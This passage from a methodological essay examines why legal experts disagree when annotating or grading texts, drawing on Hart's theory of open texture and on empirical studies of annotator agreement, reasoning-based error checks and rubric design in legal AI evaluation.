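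When scoring legal meaning, three students gave more perfect scores, while the other two more often gave a 1, the score for an obviously wrong text. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the low alpha to regular disagreement between these two groups. They suggest that the students may have drawn on context and case law that the passages did not contain. The students saw each passage without the rest of the contract and had to imagine what surrounded it.

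The scoring procedure probably enlarged the gap. Each student first chose one of three ranges: 7 to 10 for an accurate text, 2 to 6 for an imprecise one, or 1 for one that was off track. They then started from the top of the range and deducted a point for each error. If two students found the same omission and no other errors, the one whose first impression was that the text was basically accurate would give it a 9, and the one who first thought it imprecise would give it a 5.

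The instructions also left some errors open to interpretation. A text that alternated between "automobile" and "vehicle" had a consistency error, but one that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout did not. A student who thought the replacement extended the contract to bicycles had to decide whether it was another type of error.

Strictness may not explain most of the disagreement, because two students can give the same number of low scores but to different passages. If the five students differed only in strictness, they would rank the passages in much the same order. A project that finds similar rankings can try to set a common threshold or adjust for each annotator's habits. If the rankings differ too, the experts disagree about which changes matter legally, and a common threshold won't help.

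### Legal theory applied to a single passage

Some criteria come from legal theory, where scholars can explain a distinction clearly without applying it to thousands of paragraphs. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, for example, distinguished two styles of judicial reasoning. A judge in the formal style applies rules as if the law were a closed system and leaves political, social and economic choices to others. A judge in the grand style treats the law as unfinished and looks for decisions that make political, social and economic sense.

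In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) had four upper-year law students apply this distinction to paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions issued between 1870 and 2014. The students labeled each paragraph "formal" or "grand", or "none" if it did not interpret a statute or showed neither style. They developed the instructions over a semester, calculated alpha every week, and discussed the paragraphs they disagreed on most. Agreement rose after they received a chart that broke the decision into a series of questions, but alpha reached only 0.63.

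That figure includes the easier task of recognizing paragraphs that belong to neither style, which made up 68 percent of the data. The students marked their labels as low confidence for 11.2 percent of the formal paragraphs and 6.0 percent of the grand ones, but only 1.7 percent of the rest. Thalken and colleagues thought the two styles were clear as concepts but hard to match to the incomplete evidence in one paragraph. Suppose a judge writes that the words of a statute are plain, then adds that this reading also serves Congress's purpose. A reader may need the whole opinion to tell which of the two reasons decided the case.

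Koref and colleagues met a similar problem with types of argument in Czech decisions. Agreement was low for arguments from the wording of a statute, from its place in the legal system, and from practical consequences. The team tried better definitions, more examples, merged categories, flowcharts and repeated revision, but agreement on these three types improved only modestly. They judged that most of the disputed cases had good reasons for either label and that clear mistakes were rare. They mainly blamed the concepts, because most real arguments don't look like the textbook examples theorists used to build the categories.

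A court might interpret the word "delivery" in one section of a statute by looking at how the next section uses it. This argument is about both the wording and the structure of the statute. Annotators could give a paragraph several labels, but each still had to decide whether it contained one kind of argument or both. A flowchart could impose an answer, but that answer would not come from legal theory.

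### Whether abstraction by itself causes disagreement

If abstraction alone divided experts, the annotators of the Czech decisions should have agreed least on whether a whole decision was formalistic. Legal scholars have long argued about formalism, and some think the word has lost all meaning. Koref and colleagues give the example of a party that files an appeal on day 16 of a 15-day period because its lawyer was in the hospital. A formalistic judge would dismiss the appeal because the statute contains no exception. A non-formalistic judge might accept it because of the purpose of the deadline and the unfairness of a dismissal.

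The annotators had to consider how far the court relied on the text of the law, whether it preferred a narrow rule to broader principles, and whether it excluded considerations such as justice or efficiency. They also looked at whether it dismissed the case on formal grounds and how fully it explained itself. Counting arguments was not enough, because one decisive reference to a legal principle might outweigh many routine citations of statutes, and a court might quote the statute at length while criticizing a lower court for excessive formalism.

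Even so, they reached a kappa of 0.65, which is respectable for such a contested concept. The final data set contains 161 formalistic decisions and 111 others. If the annotators used the labels in about those proportions, they agreed on roughly 83 percent of decisions and disagreed on about 46 of the 272.

Part of the reason may be that the annotators read whole decisions, so they did not have to guess at missing context. They also had only two answers to choose from and many pieces of evidence for each, so two people could disagree about one argument and still reach the same verdict on the decision.

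Training probably mattered as well. The assistants were law students with a background in legal theory, led by a doctoral student in legal argumentation. They worked through more than 60 training decisions and met weekly, using instructions that the team had refined on over 200 pilot cases. This may have taught them a shared local convention instead of a meaning that other lawyers would recognize. For example, Koref and colleagues classified arguments from a statute's history as non-formalistic. They note that German lawyers could regard such arguments as formalistic, while American textualists, who favor a statute's wording, reject them. A group with different training might agree with one another just as often but label some decisions differently.

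Other criteria also don't follow a simple order from concrete to abstract. The studies in the table use different coefficients, so their figures can be compared only roughly, and only within a row. Where a cell has two figures for one criterion, they come from two parts of the same project.

| Study | Criteria with higher agreement | Criteria with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* | References to legal documents 0.91; scope of a rule 0.79 | Defined terms 0.62; powers 0.25 |
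| Koref and colleagues | Arguments from case law 0.95 and 0.94; from legal principles and values 0.76 and 0.65 | Arguments from wording 0.54 and 0.28; from practical consequences 0.20 and 0.21 |
| *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* | Background facts 0.88; rules 0.61 | Procedural history 0.45 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | Legal type of passage 0.55 | Ease of reading 0.18; legal meaning 0.10 |

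Annotators probably agree well on references and case law because these have a recognizable form, such as an article number or a case name. But they agreed more about principles and values than about arguments from wording, even though a principle is hardly more concrete than the words of a statute. They also agreed more about the scope of a rule than about which terms a provision defines. Some of these differences may be due to chance or rare labels, but they suggest that abstraction alone doesn't predict disagreement well. It is more useful to ask what in the text would count as evidence for a label, and whether the annotator can see it.

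### Hart's settled core and uncertain penumbra

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more general explanation of why legal language leaves room for disagreement. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", or people could not use it to communicate. It also has a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the clear ones and lack others. Logic can't settle these cases, so someone has to decide whether the word applies.

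Hart developed the idea in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called this uncertainty at the edges of rules "open texture". Besides the limits of language, he gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but never considered whether to choose it over children with electric toy cars. Rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also contain general words that need interpreting.

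Annotation instructions are also general rules, and Hart's account fits them well. LP-Eval required a normative statement, but the expert review suggests that LP-Eval had not fully worked out how to treat the various subtypes of norm. A definition, like the toy car, is then a case that someone has to decide when it arises. Hart's account also fits the experience of Thalken and colleagues and of Koref and colleagues, whose charts and examples reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it.

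According to Hart, there is no uniquely correct way to formulate a rule drawn from earlier cases, but lawyers often agree that a particular formulation is adequate. Similarly, LP-Eval's experts gave legal propositions from two models high marks for fidelity, although the models had worded them differently. An evaluation can therefore accept several answers and still reject others as wrong.

Floro and colleagues use Hart's distinction between core and penumbra to interpret the passages on which their French annotators disagreed. But disagreement doesn't always mean that an item falls in the penumbra. The two students who so often gave simplified insurance clauses the lowest score differed from the others on more than occasional hard cases. Open texture explains why a clause allows two readings, but not why the same people keep choosing the stricter one.

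Another difficulty is that readers can disagree even when each is confident. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that earlier research distinguishes a reader's uncertainty about a text from disagreement between readers. In Hart's penumbra the two should usually occur together, since a word there neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The students who labeled Supreme Court paragraphs flagged only 101 of 2,748 (about 4 percent) as low confidence. If they used the labels in the same proportions as the final data set, an alpha of 0.63 implies that two of them would disagree on about 18 percent of paragraphs. The comparison is rough because the alpha may come from different paragraphs, but it suggests that many disputed labels seemed clear to the person who chose them.

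An early objection to Hart may explain some of this. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller took Hart to mean that interpretation commonly means finding the meaning of individual words, such as "vehicle". Fuller's counterexample was a truck in perfect working order, used as a memorial in the park. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule excluded it without considering the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was therefore challenging Hart's core and presumably had little objection to the penumbra.

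On Fuller's view, two experts can disagree about a case that each finds easy. Suppose an insurance contract covers damage to the customer's "automobile", and the simplified version says "vehicle" instead. An annotator who goes by the words will find a clear change of meaning, because "vehicle" includes bicycles. Another who goes by the contract's purpose, which is to insure a car, may find that nothing has changed. Neither has any doubt, so a confidence rating won't reveal the problem. More examples of borderline vehicles won't solve it either, so the instructions have to state whether annotators should judge the words or the purpose.

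Much of the uncertainty in annotation data is also unrelated to open texture. A paragraph may be unclear only because the annotator can't see the rest of the opinion, or a clause because the contract defines its terms elsewhere. Hart's toy car would remain a hard case however much the judge knew about it, but whoever runs the evaluation can resolve many doubtful passages by showing annotators more of the document.

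## How to tell mistakes and missing instructions from real legal disagreement

Two lawyers may label a sentence differently because one of them clicked the wrong box or because the law supports both answers. These cases look the same in a spreadsheet, but an evaluator should correct a wrong click and may want to keep two defensible answers. The table lists six possible causes of disagreement over the asylum sentence "National authorities examine each application individually," which one lawyer labels a rule and the other a fact.

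| Cause | How it could affect the sentence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A lawyer means "rule" but clicks "fact" | Correct the label |
| Unclear instructions | Nothing tells the lawyers whether a duty in the present tense counts as a rule | Clarify the instructions and label the affected items again |
| Missing context | The lawyers can't see whether the court was stating a duty or describing a practice | Show more of the ruling |
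| Ambiguous law | The whole ruling supports both readings | Keep both labels, with the reasons |
| Differences between annotators | One lawyer sees a rule wherever a sentence has legal effects, while the other looks for binding words | Set a common standard if the project needs one, and otherwise keep both labels |
| Change over time | A lawyer grows stricter over months of work, or a new judgment changes the law | Relabel if the lawyer's standard drifted, and record the date of the law |

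Of the causes of disagreement, only ambiguous law corresponds to Hart's open texture. One cause can also be mistaken for another. For example, if the instructions don't cover duties written in the present tense, each lawyer may fall back on habit, and no one can tell from the labels alone whether the disagreement comes from a gap in the instructions or a lasting difference between the two lawyers.

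### Two human rights lawyers and 40 cases

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tried to explain why two experts disagreed about the facts behind human rights judgments. Their data set, RAVE, comes from the European Court of Human Rights. One expert had been a case lawyer at the Court, and the other was a law professor who had trained there. They refined the instructions on ten practice cases and then worked on 40 more. Those 40 cases contained 76 pairs, each made up of a case and an article that the applicant accused the state of violating.

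The experts predicted an outcome and highlighted the facts that supported it separately for each pair. Earlier studies had asked experts to find support for a violation of any of the alleged articles. Xu and colleagues thought this could lead experts to justify an outcome they did not believe in.

The facts of a case averaged 2,764 words. In each pair, one expert highlighted an average of 485 words and the other 373. The researchers compared the highlights word by word, counting common words such as "the" as unmarked. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.24, ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and exceeded 0.4 in only 13 of the 76 pairs.

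Experts could get a low kappa while agreeing about the law. The instructions told them to highlight a repeated event only once, unless the repetition mattered legally. Suppose the facts describe five postponed hearings. One expert highlights all five because the number matters, and the other highlights one as an example. Both consider the delay relevant, but four of the five passages count as disagreement when kappa is calculated.

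Xu and colleagues combined earlier classifications of disagreement with the experts' comments to build a taxonomy of causes. Some causes lie in the text and the task:

- The law may be uncertain, partly because the Convention's drafters used abstract terms.
- The account of the facts may be unclear. Court staff write it, and they differ in style and in how much they repeat.
- The task may leave out information about the allegation.

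The other causes lie with the annotators, who may work carelessly, struggle with the software, hold different views, or change their minds. The taxonomy also groups changes in case law with these causes. Each expert labeled the cases only once, so the study could not test for change over time.

### Where the two lawyers disagreed most

The researchers then chose measurable stand-ins for several causes and compared the average kappa of different groups of pairs.

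| Possible cause | Groups compared | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information about the allegation | The Court's database lists the article / omits it | 0.278 / 0.086 |
| Missing information about the allegation | Other articles / Article 6 | 0.260 / 0.150 |
| Uncertain law | Judges were unanimous / split | 0.218 / 0.344 |
| Uncertain law | Ordinary case / case the Court later selected as important | 0.242 / 0.249 |

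The database omitted some alleged articles in about a quarter of the cases. According to the experts, it mostly records an applicant's main claims and leaves out subsidiary ones. The researchers restored the missing articles before the experts started, but the experts were not told which claims were subsidiary. They reported that not knowing this affected how they read the facts. For example, a prisoner might complain mainly about cell conditions and add that no domestic court would hear the complaint. For the added claim, one lawyer might highlight only the failed complaints, while another might also highlight the conditions that led to them.

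Article 6, on fair trials, has many parts, so a lawyer who sees only "Article 6" doesn't know whether to look for delay, a biased judge or a lack of legal aid. The experts also agreed less when the facts had more paragraphs. The correlation was −0.269, so the number of paragraphs accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in kappa.

The experts agreed more on cases in which the judges' votes were split, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled by the time the experts read these cases, but they did not test this.

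The paper defines a value of 1 as meaning that the experts made the same prediction for a pair, but its discussion treats 1 as meaning that their predictions differed. The average kappa for the experts' highlights was 0.341 for pairs with a 1 and 0.225 for the rest. The overall mean was 0.24, so at most about 13 of the 76 pairs can have a 1. Two specialists are unlikely to have made the same prediction so rarely, so the discussion is probably right and their highlights overlapped more when their predictions differed. The experts said they may have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. If so, agreement on highlights is a poor measure of agreement on the law.

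Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mainly from underspecified information about the legal context. The evidence for this is strongest for the subsidiary claims, where the experts barely agreed beyond chance. But kappa was only 0.278 even for the articles that the database listed, so better information about allegations would probably not have raised agreement much. Other gaps in the task, such as the difficult rule on repetition, and real differences over which facts matter may each explain part of the remaining disagreement.

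The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. They treat the 76 pairs as independent, although pairs from the same case share facts. The researchers ran seven tests, and only the results for omitted articles and split votes would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Both experts were co-authors who helped to choose the stand-ins, so their comments don't independently confirm the results. Even so, anyone who gets a kappa of 0.24 should check for missing information before concluding that lawyers disagree about the law.

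### Labeling again and revising without seeing other answers

An evaluator can look for slips by asking annotators to label some items again without seeing their earlier answers. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, law students labeled 200 provisions in groups of two or three, then labeled 20 of them again, apparently without recognizing them.

Before this repeat, the students revised their original labels. They knew where they disagreed, but not what the others had chosen or, in groups of three, who disagreed with whom. The researchers told them not to consult one another, so that nobody would defer to a dominant colleague.

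| Label | Each student against their own earlier labels (kappa) | Students against one another (alpha) | The same after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0.39, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| If-then statement | 0.39, 0.51, −0.08 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Scope of a rule | 0.56, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Right | 0.62, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Each student labeled rights fairly consistently, but the students agreed less with one another, and revision did not help. The researchers suggest that the students had different ideas of what a right is. One disputed provision stated that inspectors "shall be empowered to contact the trial subjects directly", which could be a right or only a permission. But each student marked only one to three rights in the 20 repeated provisions, so a single changed label could have altered the result.

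The results for the if-then statements are harder to explain. One student agreed well with the other two (0.71 and 0.79) but had a kappa of −0.08 with their own earlier labels. The researchers took results like this as a sign that the students found several answers justified. But students choosing freely between justified answers should also have disagreed with one another. It is at least as likely that this student's approach had changed by the second session, or that the 20 provisions were unusual. Checking how well the three students agreed on just those 20 would help distinguish between these explanations.

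Revision sharply raised agreement on prohibitions, which suggests that many of the original disagreements were oversights. But hiding the other answers offers little protection when there are only two options, because an annotator who marked a passage and learns that someone disagrees can work out that the other person left it unmarked. An evaluator can reduce this problem by also sending back some undisputed items without telling the annotators which are which.

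The study's arbiter was supposed to correct only mistakes, so that any remaining disagreement would be genuine. After arbitration, agreement was almost perfect for most labels, and the researchers suspected that the arbiter had imposed a personal interpretation. An arbiter should therefore have to name the instruction that a label breaks before changing it.

Research outside law shows why it is useful to have annotators label the same items twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again, their scores never changed by more than one point, but alpha between people was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function. Months later, the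 expert divided the myths in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Legal evaluators who ask for highlights should check separately whether each annotator marks the same passages and gives them the same labels the second time.

A repeat sample of twenty randomly chosen provisions is too small to check rare labels. A better sample would include most of the disputed provisions, extra examples of rare labels, and some undisputed provisions for comparison. If an annotator changes a label on the second attempt, the evaluator should ask why before correcting it, because the annotator may have noticed something new.

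### Collecting reasons and checking them

When annotators write down their reasons, others can check whether a label has any support. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task outside law. Four annotators read 500 pairs of a passage and a statement, and decided whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and gave a one-sentence reason for each.

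Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators label items and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They did not have to agree on an answer. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own reason for it.

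In one example, a passage said newspaper inserts can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement said they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the passage mentioned cents, not dollars. The same annotator later rejected that reason, presumably because a low price for some inserts doesn't rule out a high price for others. But two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority vote on the reason would have missed the error.

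The 500 items originally had 878 different labels, of which 129 turned out to be errors. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected when checking their own work. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Removing rejected labels can be expected to raise alpha somewhat, so the more useful result is that items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels after self-checking. Many disagreements were therefore not errors by this definition.

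This procedure could suit legal projects because it works with a few trained people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how often the other three annotators had accepted the reasons for them. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 47 were errors. Ranking labels by the votes of 100 crowd workers turned up only 35. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first.

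Self-checking has a weakness in law because lawyers are supposed to respond to good arguments. A lawyer who changes their label after reading a colleague's reason may have been persuaded on a question that is still open. The evaluator can ask lawyers to review their own reasons before they see anyone else's. Lawyers who change a label should also say whether they had made a mistake or changed their minds, and the evaluator should count only the mistakes as errors.

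Reasons also help to identify what a disagreement is about. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the reasons from VariErr and a similar data set into eight types. Annotators sometimes gave the same type of reason for different labels. In one example, a passage described an author's hunches about management, and the statement to be labeled was that these hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators pointed out that the passage didn't address this, but one labeled the statement undecided and the other labeled it a contradiction. They disagreed about which label to use when the passage doesn't address a claim, which better instructions could settle.

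Annotators who chose the same label often had different reasons, although those who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. Two lawyers may both label a sentence as a rule, one because it contains "must" and the other because the court relied on it. They will disagree about a later sentence that has only one of these features. If a project collects reasons only for disputed items, its organizers won't learn of this difference until it causes a dispute.

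### Testing the criteria before fixing the labels

If the same criterion causes disagreement across many items, the evaluator should examine the criterion before the individual items. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*. It checks for unstable criteria, which annotators apply inconsistently, and for overlapping categories, which fit the same text even though the instructions allow only one category per text.

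The researchers used 4,699 sentences from commercial documents. Domain experts had defined three categories of persuasive content, each with three yes-or-no criteria, and five language models answered all nine questions for every sentence. The researchers used the models to stress-test the written criteria and did not treat the models' answers as correct.

Rair and colleagues measured instability by how often five models split three to two, in either direction. They left out sentences where every model had answered "no", since these would make a rare criterion look stable. The criterion "Mandatory Requirement" split the models this way most often, on 38.2 percent of 482 sentences, and all five models said "yes" to only 20.1 percent. For "Perceived Quality", the figures were 23.3 and 44.9 percent. Rair and colleagues think "mandatory" was unstable because nobody had specified whether it meant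 required by law, by a contract or by the way a product works.

Their measure of overlap is a simple ratio:

overlap = sentences that fit at least two categories / sentences that fit at least one

The result was 870 out of 1,951, or 44.6 percent. Clearer definitions wouldn't fix this, because a sentence can promise both speed and comfort. The designer has to allow several labels per sentence, merge categories or decide which category takes priority.

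To find the cause of an overlap, the researchers also calculated how often one criterion applied when another did, in both directions. Suppose annotators mark 20 legal powers, 15 of which at least one annotator also marks as obligations. Then 75 percent of the powers are also marked as obligations. If there are 400 obligations in total, less than 4 percent of them are also marked as powers.

Five procurement experts then labeled 389 of the sentences with a single category each. They split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that had overlapped most in the models' answers. For that pair, experts used both categories on 37.5 percent of the relevant sentences, compared with 16.5 and 14.9 percent for the other two pairs. This supports the test of overlap, but it doesn't confirm that "Mandatory Requirement" was unstable for people, because the experts did not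 answer the nine questions. Models with similar training may also share a misunderstanding that lawyers would not have, or agree on a point that divides lawyers.

A legal project with two annotators can't look for near-ties, since every disagreement is one against one. It can still leave out the items that both rejected, which lowers agreement on the French court decisions from two-thirds of the passages to 56 percent.

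### A statistical model of readings and errors

With enough labels, a statistical model can estimate how much disagreement comes from the items and how much from the annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapted such a model from psychology and survey research. If an item has one correct answer for everyone, then

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

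Here Y is the answer that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t. The term μ is the shared truth, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as strictness, and σ covers passing influences such as tiredness. When the answers are categories, the sum represents the tendency to give the correct label, and a standard function turns it into a probability.

If annotators can have different correct answers, the model replaces μ(j) with

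μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j)

where δ is how far annotator i's settled reading of item j departs from the shared one. Applied to the asylum sentence, β is high if the sentence is confusing for everyone. A lawyer who calls most sentences rules has a distinctive ρ. If that lawyer has a considered view of this particular sentence, it belongs in δ, and a wrong click belongs in σ.

Separating δ from σ requires annotators to label the same items again, because a wrong click and a considered reading look the same in a single label. Estimating how much lawyers in general differ in strictness requires more than two lawyers, but a simple count can still reveal an unusual annotator. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7 percent of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent.

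To test whether annotators share one truth, Chew and colleagues used the second round of VariErr, in which all four annotators judged one another's reasons. They modeled the chance that judge k accepts the label and reason that annotator i gave for item j:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + item(j) + annotator(i) + judge(k) + pair(i, k)

The pair term measures whether some people are especially likely to accept each other's reasons. According to Chew and colleagues, a single shared truth is plausible if acceptance varies mainly between items. Large differences between people or pairs point to individual truths.

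The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for the annotators who wrote the reasons. In a typical case, a judge accepted a reason about 90 percent of the time. That chance falls to about 77 percent if the judge is one standard deviation stricter than average, about 78 percent if the item is one standard deviation harder, and about 86 percent if the pairing is one standard deviation less favorable.

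Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the figures are mixed. Items mattered almost as much as judges and far more than pairs. A judge who rejects more of everyone's reasons may be stricter rather than reading the text differently. The pairs also include annotators judging their own reasons, so some of the pair effect may come from people approving their own work. Chew and colleagues warn that people may accept each other's reasons because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Lawyers from the same firm could do this too.

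Another of their results bears on VariErr's definition of an error. Whether annotators rejected their own reasons depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the item. In the model, a typical annotator rejects about 7 percent of their own reasons, while someone one standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21 percent. These estimates come from only four people, but they suggest that a count of self-reported errors partly measures how self-critical the annotators are. A legal project should therefore report the count for each lawyer.

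Clearer items and instructions are worth paying for if experts share a single true answer, but if each expert has their own, the project needs more annotators and repeated labels. Most legal projects have too few experts to fit the full model, but they can still record whether each lawyer gave the same label again, stood by their reason, and accepted the other lawyer's reason.

### One disputed provision

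The students in the EU study disagreed about a provision that began "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework to ensure that". Some read it as an obligation and some as a power, meaning authority to impose rules on others. Suppose two lawyers, Anna and Ben, disagree in the same way, and their instructions allow only one label.

A month later, both label the provision again as part of a larger batch. Anna chooses "obligation" again and Ben chooses "power" again, so a wrong click is unlikely. They also keep their labels when the evaluator returns the provision for revision. If Ben had switched to "obligation" and explained that he had misread the sentence, the evaluator could have corrected his label and stopped there.

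The evaluator now asks for reasons. Anna writes that "shall" leaves member states no choice. Ben writes that a legal framework imposes rules on other people, which fits the definition of a power. Each accepts the other's reason. They agree that the provision requires states to use their authority, but they can record either the requirement or the authority, not both.

The evaluator first checks the other provisions and finds that most of the powers in the data are also obligations. The evaluator therefore changes the instructions to allow both labels and sends back every provision that either lawyer had marked as a power.

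This time Anna and Ben both mark an obligation, but only Ben adds a power. Anna explains that the framework might consist of internal arrangements that bind nobody outside the government. The evaluator checks whether Ben marks more powers than Anna throughout the data. If so, the two may need a common threshold for marking a power. Otherwise, the dispute probably concerns this provision, and the evaluator shows them the rest of the regulation.

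Suppose a later article requires states to fine companies that break the rules, so Anna adds "power". The disagreement then came from missing context. Suppose instead that the regulation lets each state choose between binding rules and internal arrangements. If Anna and Ben keep their labels but accept each other's reasons, the evaluator has good grounds to treat this as real legal disagreement. The record should keep both labels, the reasons and the date, because a court may later decide the question.

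## How rubrics and side-by-side comparisons change expert judgments

Anna and Ben disagreed less once their instructions let them mark a provision as both an obligation and a power, though neither lawyer had changed their mind about the law. How often experts agree depends partly on how the evaluator asks the question, so when agreement is low, the evaluator may need to change the question rather than the experts.

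Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that annotators label the same object differently depending on whether they answer a factual question about it or judge whether it breaks a rule. Similarly, a lawyer might report that a simplified clause leaves out an exception but still accept that it keeps the original's legal meaning.

### Imposing one reading or asking for the annotator's own

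*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Under prescriptive instructions, every annotator applies the same specified reading of a criterion, whatever they think of it, while under descriptive instructions annotators give their own view. For example, a prescriptive instruction might be "Count a definition as a norm if it determines who has a duty," and a descriptive one might be "Would you call this sentence a norm?"

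The researchers tested the difference on 60 people, who labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered whether they personally found each post hateful. A second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
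|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

The short definition did not raise agreement. The control group disagreed about mostly the same posts as the people who gave their own view, which suggests that both groups relied on personal opinion. A legal evaluation that asks whether a statement is "normative" and adds a one-line definition may have the same problem. Röttger and colleagues warn that such labels neither capture a range of opinions well nor reflect one standard consistently.

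Prescriptive instructions make sense when someone has the authority to choose the reading, as a law firm does for its own drafting standards. Any disagreement then points to a mistake or a gap in the instructions, and outsiders can read the chosen standard and object to it. But the kappa of 0.78 is not evidence that the guidelines defined hate speech well.

Descriptive instructions are better for finding out what lawyers think and which items divide them. They are also expensive to use, since a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, by Röttger and colleagues' estimate.

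Prescriptive instructions also fail to produce agreement on cases they don't cover. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners grade the same 15 exam answers under the official grading regulation. Agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for ten of the answers but −0.34 for the other five, which all concerned one question about company directors. The regulation did not specify how to grade a candidate who reached the correct result without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

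Grading schemes bring legal graders' scores closer together. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which the graders had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another German exam, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a scheme and 2.94 among those with one.

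### Splitting an answer into small pieces

Evaluators can also ask experts about parts of an answer instead of the whole. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers tended to check an answer one assertion at a time, then look for omissions.

LeMAJ copies this procedure. A language model splits an answer into "Legal Data Points", each a self-contained piece of information. A grader, who may be a lawyer or a model, tags each point as correct, incorrect, or correct but irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. Four formulas turn the counts into scores:

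- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
- recall = correct / (correct + missing)
- relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, a model answers a question about payment terms in a contract. It makes two correct and relevant points, that payment follows a schedule and that invoices are due within 45 days. It also makes an irrelevant point, that an order form may set different terms, and omits that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Correctness is therefore 1 (2/2), while precision, recall and relevance are all 2/3.

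The researchers tested whether splitting answers into data points improves agreement. Legal experts rated 150 whole answers about contracts on five-point scales for correctness and relevance, and also tagged the data points in each answer. Agreement on correctness was 0.77 for whole answers and 0.88 with tagging, but agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. The figures for individual contracts suggest that these are simple shares of matching scores, not corrected for chance. If so, tagging raised the number of answers on which the experts matched from 115 to 132 for correctness, and from 80 to 81 for relevance.

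Some of the gain in agreement on correctness may come from how the formulas classify errors. Suppose an answer contains no false statement but leaves something out. On the five-point scale, one lawyer might call it "completely correct" and another "mostly correct". With data points, an omission affects only relevance, so both lawyers would give full marks for correctness. Matching scores were also likely because most of the answers were entirely correct.

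Relevance depends on what the question called for, which splitting can't settle. Lawyers may disagree, for example, about whether a question about payment terms covers suspension for late payment. The results also varied by contract. Agreement on relevance rose from six to nine of the 11 answers about a strategic alliance, but fell from seven to four of the 15 about an outsourcing agreement.

A rubric gives graders less freedom because its writers decide in advance what an answer must contain. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, experts first agreed on standards for common situations, such as missing context or uncertain law, and then wrote criteria for individual questions. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, a separate group of experts checked the rubrics. If rubric writers disagree about what a good answer needs, they have to resolve it before grading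 starts, so the graders' agreement figure won't show that disagreement.

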